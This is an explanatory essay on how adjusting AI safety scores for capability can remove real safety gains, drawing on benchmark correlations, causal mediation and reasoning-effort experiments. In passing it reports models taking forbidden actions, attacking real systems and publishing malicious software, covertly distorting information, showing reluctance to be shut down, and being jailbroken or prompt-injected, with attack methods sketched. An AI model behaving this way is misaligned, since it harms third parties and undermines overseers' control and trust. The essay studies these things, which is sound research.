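# Adjusting for a mediator: how controlling for capability can remove real gains from AI safety scores

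## What a capability-adjusted safety score is

Developers test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, for safe behaviour and skill. A safety score is a model's result on one of the safety tests, where higher means safer. It might measure how often the model refuses to help with a crime, or how seldom it endorses a popular falsehood. A capability score is one number for the model's general ability, usually built from several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The two scores often rise together from one model to the next, so some researchers compare models on a capability-adjusted safety score, which is the part of the safety score left after removing what capability predicts.

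Suppose a company releases a model that scores higher than the previous one on both capability and safety. An analyst estimates how much of the safety gain to expect from the added capability alone and subtracts that amount, leaving an adjusted score that shows little or no improvement. The subtraction may have removed a gain that came only from the model being better at taking tests. But the adjusted score can be the same when the new model really does cause less harm because it better understands what people want or what is true, and then the subtraction has removed a real improvement.

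### Building the capability score

No single test measures general ability, so researchers combine many. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, July 2024), a study led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, started with twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). These included MMLU (academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and several tests of common sense. The team put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then turned each row into a single number in three steps.

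The first step puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average over all the models from its results and dividing by the standard deviation. A result of +1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model on that benchmark. The symbol $z_{ij}$ denotes the standardized result of model $i$ on benchmark $j$.

The second step is principal component analysis. Each model is a point in a space with twelve axes, one for each benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. It is described by weights $w_j$, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this direction runs from models that are weak at nearly everything to models that are strong at nearly everything.

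The third step projects each model onto that direction, which comes to a weighted sum of its standardized results:

$$C_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

$C_i$ is the capability score. Among the chat models in the study, it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. The scores have meaning only within this set of models, because zero is the set's average. To add GPT-4o, Ren and colleagues had to recompute every model's score.

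They did this separately for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The first component reduces each model's benchmark results to one number. It captured 78.3% of the variance in those results for the base models and 70.8% for the chat models, which had twelve results each.

Newer data show a similar but somewhat less tidy pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis to 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks and again found a strong "positive manifold", psychologists' term for positive correlations among all the tests in a battery. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It also maintains a capability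 score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives harder benchmarks more weight. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

It is less clear what the single number stands for. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of benchmarks created since 2023 accounts for only about half the variance. A second, borderline significant component separates models that are good at acting as agents from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models cluster at the agentic end. The post describes two explanations that would produce nearly the same data. In one, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything. In the other, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The difference matters for safety scores because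 "capability" is one thing that could plausibly affect a model's behaviour under the first explanation, but an average over many things, only some of which may bear on safety, under the second.

### The correlations in *Safetywashing*

With a capability score for each model in hand, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on a long list of safety benchmarks and computed the Spearman correlation between the two scores. Spearman's measure compares rankings: it is 100% if the two scores put the models in the same order, −100% if the orders are exactly reversed, and near zero if they are unrelated. They did the same for training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making each model. Some of the results for chat models:

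| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | conversation closer to what people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | less social stereotyping | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG attacks | more resistance to machine-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
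| MACHIAVELLI (utility score) | less harmful play in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | less echoing of the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | less knowledge of use for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team treated anything below 40% as low. So ETHICS and TruthfulQA track general ability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does. The biosecurity figure follows almost directly from how the benchmark is scored, since a model counts as safer the fewer hazardous questions it can answer.

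These are facts about models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama-2, Falcon and Qwen-1.5, and shouldn't be read as a description of current systems. One of them is uncertain even for those older models. The NeurIPS proceedings version of the study, which used 24 base and 22 chat models, gives MACHIAVELLI correlations of +0.46 to +0.55, and there Ren and colleagues conclude that power-seeking falls as capability grows. The other version gives −46.1% to −53.0% for the same three measures. The sizes match almost exactly, and both versions describe the scores as negated so that higher is safer, so a flipped sign in one of them seems the likeliest explanation. The rest of the table does not have this problem; the proceedings give 0.83 for TruthfulQA and −0.73 for sycophancy.

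The study's name refers to the worry that companies can present ordinary scaling as safety work if bigger models automatically score better on a "safety" benchmark. Nobody can then tell whether there has been any differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what general capability gains would have brought anyway. Ren and colleagues judged around half of the benchmarks they examined to be open to this kind of misuse.

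The researchers report how safety scores correlate with capability, but they do not subtract capability from the scores. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report this correlation, that designers look for safety properties that do not correlate with capability, and that developers claim safety improvements only where there has been differential progress. They mention metrics that control for capability as one possible norm for using a benchmark, but they are pessimistic about them, writing that such norms "have historically been weak". Early research on whether image classifiers withstand corrupted pictures had proposed metrics of this kind, and later work drifted away from them.

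Their preferred remedy is to choose a better measurement in the first place. One example is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, whatever its calibration. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error alone. Dropping the second term removes capability from the measurement by design, without a regression.

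Somewhat surprisingly, given the study's reputation, Ren and colleagues also write in the NeurIPS version that if a meaningful safety metric correlates strongly with capability, "this is a good outcome", because scaling may largely solve the problem. They would put research effort elsewhere, but they don't call the gain unreal.

### Three ways to adjust

Other researchers do adjust, and they do it in three ways that share one idea: compare safety while holding the capability score fixed.

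**A residual score.** Fit a line that predicts safety from capability across a set of models, then give each model the distance between its actual score and the line:

$$r_i = S_i - (\hat a + \hat b\, C_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is the safety score, and $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the fitted intercept and slope. This adjustment is called residualization. A model with a positive residual is safer than its capability predicts. If a new model scores 5 points higher than the old one and the fitted line predicts a 3-point rise from its extra capability, the residual rises by 2. Where the slope is negative, as it would have been for sycophancy in 2024, the adjustment favors more capable models. A more capable model that is less sycophantic than expected has a positive residual, even if it is more sycophantic than its predecessor.

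Machine learning had a score like this before language models were a safety concern. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers on standard photographs and on "shifted" photographs from somewhat different sources. For some of the test sets, accuracy on the standard photographs predicted accuracy on the shifted ones almost perfectly. They therefore defined "effective robustness" as accuracy on the shifted photographs beyond what a curve fitted to ordinary models predicts. In their motivating example, one classifier falls from 80% to 75% when the photographs change, and another falls from 90% to 76%. They want to call the first more robust, although the second labels more of the shifted photographs correctly and would be the better choice for someone who only needs them labelled.

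Taori and colleagues saw this difficulty and paired their score with an unadjusted one, "relative robustness", which is the change in accuracy on the shifted photographs when a technique is applied to a model. They wanted a useful technique to do well on both measures, because a technique can raise the adjusted score while making the classifier worse on both sets. Something close to this happened on one of their tests, which was built from video frames. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations (small changes crafted to fool them) averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, while average relative robustness, measured on models with the common ResNet50 design, was −8.5 points.

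**A regression with capability as a covariate.** Here the analyst has a treatment in mind, meaning the change or difference whose effect on safety is in question, such as a new safety method, more training compute or a different developer. Let $T_i$ be 1 for models with the treatment and 0 for the rest, and fit

$$S_i = a + d\,T_i + b\,C_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient $d$ estimates how much safer treated models are than untreated ones with the same capability score. It need not equal the difference in average residual scores between the two groups. The line behind a residual score ignores the treatment, so if the treated models are also the more capable ones, its slope soaks up some of the treatment's own effect.

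**A partial correlation.** This asks whether two quantities still go together once capability has been taken out of both. The recipe, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) sets it out for a different set of control variables, is to regress each quantity on the controls, keep the two sets of residuals, and correlate them:

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(r_S, r_X)$$

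The rank version converts everything to ranks first. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used it in *Safety, or Just Capability?* to audit safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. For capability, they used a simple average of standardized results on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rather than a principal component. They found that models that refused or failed at more of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark also tended to resist jailbreak prompts better, with a partial correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. Resampling developers gave a wide interval, from +0.17 to +0.97, and some agreement is expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Capability had almost no correlation with jailbreak resistance in this group (+0.08), so the adjustment had little to remove from the jailbreak scores.

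In the same audit, the correlation between capability and safety varied with the set of models. Among the original 21 models, more capable ones did worse on a test of whether they would blackmail people or leak documents in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). With 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the data were not enough to tell whether the relation had really changed. After adjusting safety ranks for capability, Wang and colleagues still found sizeable differences between developers. They warn that "None of this is causal".

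### Confounders, mediators and colliders

That warning applies to all three methods. Each describes how safety varies among models with equal capability scores. Interpreting the result as the effect of a treatment requires stating what causes what, and the vocabulary for doing so comes mainly from statistics and epidemiology.

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) defines a cause as something that, when changed, changes an outcome. A causal diagram shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, with no chain of arrows leading back to its starting point. The analyst makes an assumption about whether one variable directly affects another both by drawing an arrow between them and by leaving it out.

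A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study finding that people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. Bookshelves do not protect gums. Wealthier and better-educated people own more of them and also get more dental care:

bookshelves ← social position → gum disease

The association between owning a bookshelf and gum health disappears when we compare people of the same social position. That is the correct result, because buying a bookshelf doesn't affect gum health. Analysts must adjust for confounders like social position to estimate a treatment's effect.

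A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, and diabetes raises the risk of death:

obesity → diabetes → death

Researchers who compare obese and non-obese people with the same diabetes status understate the danger of obesity, because causing diabetes is one of the main ways obesity kills. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* cites a review by Flegal and colleagues in which 34 of 97 studies were "possibly over-adjusted" in this way. Overadjustment bias is the general name for this mistake, in which an analyst wants to estimate a treatment's total effect but controls for a mediator or a proxy for one.

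A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and holding it fixed creates an association between them. Poor tooth-cleaning and a faulty immune response can each lead to gum disease:

poor cleaning → gum disease ← faulty immune response

Suppose poor brushing and an immune problem can each cause gum disease, but are unrelated in the general population. Among patients with gum disease they will still be linked, because a patient who brushes well probably has the immune problem. Researchers who study only these patients could conclude that brushing well damages the immune system.

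Taori and colleagues call standard accuracy a "confounder" of robustness, and people often describe capability the same way when discussing safety benchmarks. In the causal sense, capability is a confounder only if it causes both the treatment and the safety score. A variable that merely correlates with both could be a confounder, a mediator or a collider.

When there is a mediator, the total effect of a treatment on an outcome splits into an indirect effect, which passes through the mediator, and a direct effect, which does not. Suppose a new training method raises a model's safety score by 5 points. Of those, 2 come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and 3 come from making it more capable, so that it misreads fewer requests and gets fewer facts wrong. Capability is the mediator here, so the direct effect is 2 points and the indirect effect is 3. A user who switches to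 the new model gets the total effect of 5 points.

The parts can also have opposite signs. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulate the effect of education on breast cancer, with smoking as the mediator. In their simulation, education lowers the risk by making women less likely to smoke but raises it by other routes, for a total increase of 2 percentage points. Holding smoking fixed changes the increase to 13 points, because it removes the protective path and leaves the harmful ones. So adjusting for a mediator can make an effect look larger. A safety method that also made a model more capable, and thereby more sycophantic, could look better after adjustment than it is in use.

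Correlations alone cannot show which diagram is right, because a confounder and a mediator can produce the same pattern of associations among three variables, and a regression returns the same coefficient for both. The invented method's 3 indirect points exist only if making a model more capable changes how safely it behaves. A ranking of 26 chat models from 2023 and 2024 cannot establish that, since the models also differed in developer, data and safety training.

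## Does greater capability make models behave more safely?

Greater capability could make a model behave more safely in four ways. A more capable model may better understand what the user wants. It may know more of the relevant facts and so mislead people less often. It may be better at foreseeing an action's consequences. It may also be better at applying a written policy, such as a developer's rules on dangerous requests, to cases its writers didn't anticipate.

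The ideal experiment would make a model more capable, change nothing else about it, and observe its behavior. Nobody can do exactly that, because any training that adds ability also changes other things. The closest substitute is to vary the model's reasoning effort. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users or developers can limit how long that reasoning gets. Changing the limit doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Longer reasoning usually improves results in mathematics and programming, so researchers can make the same model more capable by raising the limit.

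Raising a model's reasoning effort doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which extra reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered at once, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. A higher reasoning setting also makes a model slower. Thinking longer about a question is different from having learned more, so experiments on reasoning effort provide little evidence about the knowledge a model gains from a larger training run.

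### Applying a written policy to a new case

This route has the best experimental support. Relevant evidence would show a model breaking a fixed rule less often as it reasons more, in situations its training did not cover.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resisted attacks better when they reasoned more. They did not train the models against the attacks they used. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text inside a marked section of the prompt. An attacker filled that section with material designed to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. One common attack pastes in a long series of examples in which the attack has already worked. For any given number of examples, its success rate fell towards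 zero as the model reasoned more. The results were much the same when a model answered questions from a web page in which an attacker had planted instructions.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview produce forbidden material, such as extremist content, at five levels of reasoning. The team hid the level from them and shuffled the order. The attackers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the team then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

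| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, though little changed between levels 2 and 4. The fall in attack success from 36% to 19% may overstate the benefit of reasoning, because the prompts tried at level 1 were probably stronger. They had all already beaten a model that reasoned more, while those tried at level 5 had beaten only a model that reasoned less.

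The benefit of more reasoning mostly disappeared where it was unclear what the rule required. Zaremba and colleagues gave an AI attacker a list of harmful requests and up to 25 attempts to get each one answered. The attacker kept succeeding at every reasoning level. Early on, it usually removed any sign of bad intent from the request. A general answer to the reworded request might not break the developer's policy, but the automatic grader compared the answer with the original request and could still count it as harmful. More reasoning did help against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks.

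The team lists four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack: someone must have written a policy, and the model must be able to tell instructions from data, must know the policy, and must be able to apply it to the case at hand. Their results bear only on the last requirement. Reasoning can make a policy work better only if someone has already written one.

*Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a training method that relies on a model's ability to reason. OpenAI taught its reasoning models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason about that text before answering. The method's effect on safety is hard to divide into a direct part and an indirect part that comes through capability, because teaching the specifications is safety work but helps only a model that can reason about them.

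OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, later used the method against "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the method cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests. But Apollo Research points out that the bad behaviour would disappear whether the model had absorbed the policy or had noticed it was being tested. A more capable model is presumably better at noticing tests, so greater capability could also raise safety scores in a way that doesn't benefit users.

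How much a model gains from extra reasoning seems to depend on its earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that differences in model size do not explain the pattern. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the base model as the source of unsafe behaviour in models trained to deliberate. So a given rise in capability may not add a fixed number of points to a safety score. The 3 indirect points in the invented example might shrink to 1 in a model with poorer safety training.

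The robustness gains from extra reasoning might even reverse in some settings. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, reproduced the gains in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when they assumed that an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This is probably because a longer chain of reasoning has more places for forbidden content to appear.

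### Understanding what the user wants

A model that understands people better should both help with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. If one of these rates falls while the other rises, the model has only become more or less cautious.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured how often four open models refused harmful and harmless prompts with reasoning switched on and off. They used 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts and sampled 32 answers per prompt in each condition. For 70% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, the majority response, refusal or compliance, was the same in both conditions. Reasoning did not improve both refusal rates in any model. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to become too compliant when they reasoned, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too much.

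These models mostly seem to decide whether to comply before they reason. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one answer that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier could tell which was which 84% to 95% of the time. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Deciding early isn't a fault in itself, as the researchers acknowledge, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly fine. The more damaging result is that the extra reasoning did not make the models more discerning. These models have 7 to 20 billion parameters, though, and larger ones may do better.

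A model can also misunderstand an instruction by taking it too literally. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of software bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did this in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort, rising to 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% at successively higher settings. The paper reports no significant effect (p = 0.083 for the trend), but the test could not have found one with only four settings. Four settings can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect trend has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The confidence intervals, about 7 points either way, are more informative, and they are consistent with a modest gain or none. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect than any increase in reasoning effort.

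### Foreseeing consequences

Evidence that greater capability makes models behave more safely would be a fixed model choosing less harmful actions when it has more opportunity to work out what will happen. Two studies from October 2026 come close to testing this.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 prompts that ask a model to act where two physical consequences are at stake. At low effort, models often gave priority to protecting a particular subject instead of weighing the two outcomes. When only the effort setting changed, several models did this less as effort rose, but others did not. The content of the reasoning also affected the choice. Inserting a passage about the priority of protection into the reasoning made models more likely to make the protective choice.

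The second study, *RT-Safe* (2026), shows that better foresight can fail to improve safety. Eight models steered an agent through an environment that keeps moving while the model thinks. On 36 hard tasks, raising effort from the default to a higher setting barely changed the completion rate (94.1% to 94.8%), while collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. Four of the models made steadily more progress along the route per decision as effort increased, but these better decisions came too late.

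In mediation terms, raising the effort could affect safety through better decisions and through delay, and the harm from delay outweighed any benefit from better decisions. A robot's owner cares about the total effect, which was harmful here. Foresight may still improve safety, and tests with a faster model could reveal that benefit.

### Attitudes to being switched off

All four routes concern a model that would behave well if it understood more. They give no reason to expect more reasoning to change a model's inclinations when it already understands the situation.

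Gema and colleagues ran 15 tests of such inclinations at different reasoning lengths. One includes questions such as how the model feels about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's hardly changed. The researchers concentrated on this test because its trends were clear. Results on most of the others were flat or noisy, so the 13-point drop is not typical of the effect of longer reasoning.

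The drop is also hard to interpret. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its own survival, but with a long reasoning budget it described a reluctance to stop and often wondered whether that reluctance was genuine or simulated. The denials may be a habit from training that longer reasoning undoes, or the longer answers may be a kind of essay-writing with no bearing on how the model acts. Either way, evaluators who test a model at only one reasoning budget could get a misleading safety score.

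*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents turn against the people they work for, gives another reason not to generalise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned fully about its situation in 99.8% of cases and almost never misbehaved, but across all the models, deeper reasoning was not consistently associated with more or less misbehaviour.

### Knowing the facts

If greater knowledge makes models safer, they should tell people fewer falsehoods as they learn more. This is partly true almost by definition, because a model that has learned that a medical claim is a myth won't repeat it by mistake, and a patient who asks about it is better off. This is probably why scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose so closely with capability in the 2024 correlations.

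But a model can know the truth and say something else. *The MASK Benchmark*, which Richard Ren, first author of *Safetywashing*, published with another group of colleagues in March 2025, measures accuracy and honesty separately. The researchers first ask a model about a fact in neutral terms to establish what it believes. They then give it a reason to lie, for instance by asking it to write publicity for a company with something to hide. Accuracy is whether the model's belief matches the truth, and honesty is whether its statement under pressure matches its belief.

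Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, although intervening on the models' internal activations did improve honesty. A safety test that counts false statements includes both mistakes and lies, and greater capability reduces only the mistakes. That reduction is a real benefit to users, regardless of how the model would behave under pressure.

### Comparisons across models

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) found almost no sign in *PropensityBench* that more capable models behaved more safely, as they should on any test of behaviour if capability made models safer in every respect. The researchers gave agents a task, a permitted tool and a forbidden one, and told them what harm the forbidden tool would do. The permitted tool always returned an error. The researchers then pressed the agent to finish the task with up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, and counted the scenarios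 in which it used the forbidden tool.

The twelve models' scores ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety on this test had a correlation of about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote between chatbots' answers. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely separate from the inclination to cause harm.

That conclusion may be right, but the correlation is weak support for it. With only twelve models, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.6, even if we treat models from the same developer as independent. The families also pull in different directions:

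| Comparison | Use of the forbidden tool |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 70B | 66.5% to 55.4% |
| OpenAI o3-mini to o3 | 33.2% to 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% to 79.0% |

Of the three comparisons, the Llama one comes closest to isolating capability, because the two models belong to the same generation and differ mainly in size. The larger model was safer by 11 points. One pair is weak evidence, but a pooled correlation of 0.10 would not reveal a pattern like this.

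The design of the test matters even more, because PropensityBench tells every model most of what a more capable one might have worked out for itself. The prompt states the policy, explains the consequences and makes clear that both tools would finish the task. When asked directly, the models said in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool. The benchmark therefore measures what models do when they already understand the rules, so a weak link between capability and safe behavior is unsurprising.

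In one variation, the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the description and the warnings. Average use rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and use by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The name would not have affected a model that judged tools by their effects, so better understanding might help in this case.

Advice to people in difficult circumstances is a better test of whether understanding helps. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people whose situation rules out the obvious options, such as a student who cannot attend a funeral abroad because of a travel ban. The person asking never states the constraint, so the model has to infer it. An AI judge scored answers from 15 models from 1 to 5 on criteria including how well the model grasped the situation, whether the person could act on the advice,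 and how safe the advice would be to follow.

The researchers call the second rating "Capability", after the economist Amartya Sen's use of the word, but "feasibility" is a clearer name because it describes the advice rather than the general ability that a capability score measures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility and 0.09 points lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on feasibility but only 0.11 higher on safety. Both stronger models also understood people's situations better. OpenAI's models improved more on safety, gaining 0.49 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly because the advice was less likely to get someone physically hurt or arrested.

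Across all 15 models, by contrast, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.95 between a model's safety rating and its overall rating, which excludes safety. Without the four weakest models, the correlation is still about 0.70. Someone could therefore cite HearsayBench for or against the claim that better models give safer advice.

Neither correlation shows whether greater capability makes models safer. The correlation can be weak even when capability improves safety, if something else offsets the improvement. Suppose that extra capability adds 3 points to a model's safety score, but the developers with the most capable models do less to train them to refuse dangerous requests, which lowers the score by 3 points. The scores then show no relation to capability, even though extra capability raised them by 3 points. Something similar may explain why more capable chat models in 2024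 were slightly worse at resisting machine-generated jailbreaks, even though o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they reason more. A study can also miss a link if its set of models is small or narrow, or if its test doesn't require understanding.

Capability and safety can be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. A developer with a large budget can afford both more computing power and more safety training, and its models will then score well on both counts. In HearsayBench, the same AI judge gives both the overall rating and the safety rating, using the same answers, so a bias toward polished writing would raise both. The within-family comparisons avoid some of these problems, but new versions of a model differ in training as well as in ability. Despite their faults, the experiments on reasoning effort remain the better evidence.

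### A wrong belief and a reckless disposition

Real failures can involve poor understanding and bad inclinations at once. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

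In July, Anthropic had described three of these incidents mainly as cases of mistaken belief, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. If mistaken belief fully explained the incidents, greater capability would have prevented them, because a more capable model would have recognized that the targets were real and stopped.

Anthropic changed its account in September and now describes two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository and kept writing in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. When the investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately,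 the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had said so only about 1% of the time, even though it was able to recognise the evidence.

In something close to the ideal experiment, the investigators then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went out of bounds stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

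The belief played some part, since removing all doubt changed what the model did. But doubt was not enough to make it stop, and a careful agent would have stopped well before it was certain. An internal research model with roughly the same capabilities stopped its attack once it concluded that its surroundings were real, although reruns suggest this was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when the investigators added hints that it did not have permission.

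In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it thinks changes in training probably reduced biased reasoning in its newer models. The newer models are also more capable, but that alone doesn't show that capability caused the drop.

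### Where the path holds

Greater capability most plausibly improves two kinds of safety score. Models that reason more are better at sticking to a clear rule when someone tries to trick them into breaking it, at least when they have learned the rule and the attacker sees only the answer. Models that know more make fewer factual mistakes. If the invented safety score measured either of these, an analyst could reasonably believe that the 3 indirect points are real.

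It is doubtful whether greater capability helps models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, notice that an instruction rests on a mistake, or give advice that is safe in the user's circumstances. The experiments are small or have mixed results, and most of the relevant ones used weaker models than today's best. There is little sign that capability in general makes models more honest under pressure or more likely to resist a forbidden shortcut, because they already know the truth or the rule.

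Greater capability reduces some kinds of safety. Extra reasoning led to more collisions in tasks where the environment keeps changing while the model reasons, and it made models easier to attack when the attacker could read the reasoning. The WMDP biosecurity test treats hazardous knowledge as unsafe, so greater capability tends to worsen a model's safety score. In these cases, the 3 indirect points would be a loss, and adjusting for capability would hide it.

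## How adjustment subtracts the gains that pass through capability

Greater capability probably helps models on some safety tests, such as keeping to a clear rule under attack. If it does, an analyst who compares models at equal capability subtracts a real gain. Two equations give the size of the loss, which depends on the method of adjustment and on how well the capability score measures capability.

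All the numbers in this model are invented. Imagine a large set of language models, half of which had a new training method. Let $T$ be 1 for those models and 0 for the rest, and suppose a coin toss decided which models got the method, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average. The method changes capability, and both the method and capability change safety:

$$C = aT + u$$

$$S = bT + cC + e$$

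Here $a$ is the capability that the method adds, $c$ is the number of safety points that each unit of capability adds, and $b$ is what the method adds to safety by every other route. Everything else that affects capability goes into $u$, and everything else that affects safety goes into $e$. These two are unrelated to each other and to the treatment. (The letters $a$ and $b$ had other meanings in the earlier regression equation.) Putting the first equation into the second gives

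$$S = (b + ac)\,T + cu + e$$

The total effect is therefore $b + ac$, where $b$ is the direct effect and $ac$ is the indirect effect. In the running example, $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 3$, so the total effect is 5 points. Comparing the two groups' average safety scores without adjustment recovers this total.

### Comparing models of equal capability

With these numbers, the average safety scores at two levels of capability are:

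| | Capability 0 | Capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 0 | 3 |
| With the method | 2 | 5 |

The average untreated model has a capability of 0 and the average treated model has a capability of 1, so using the method on a typical model moves it from the top left of the table to the bottom right, a gain of 5 points. A regression with capability as a covariate compares models in the same column, where the gap is 2. At any capability $C = k$, treated models average $b + ck$ and untreated models average $ck$, so the gap is $b$ whatever $a$ and $c$ are.

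The untreated models in the right-hand column are as capable as a typical treated model, so something other than the method, perhaps better data, must have made them more capable than most untreated models. That extra capability gave them 3 safety points, the same number that the treated models gained because the method made them more capable. The regression therefore estimates how much safer the method makes a model than some other way of making it equally capable. That comparison is sometimes useful, but a developer deciding whether to use the method usually wants to know about the full 5-point gain.

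The result is worse if the method has no direct effect ($b = 0$) and improves safety only by making the model better at understanding what people mean. The method still raises the safety score by 3 points, and if the test is a good one, users run into less harmful behaviour. But the regression coefficient is zero, and so is the partial correlation between the method and the safety score, because nothing else connects the two once capability is fixed. The analyst would therefore report that the method does nothing for safety.

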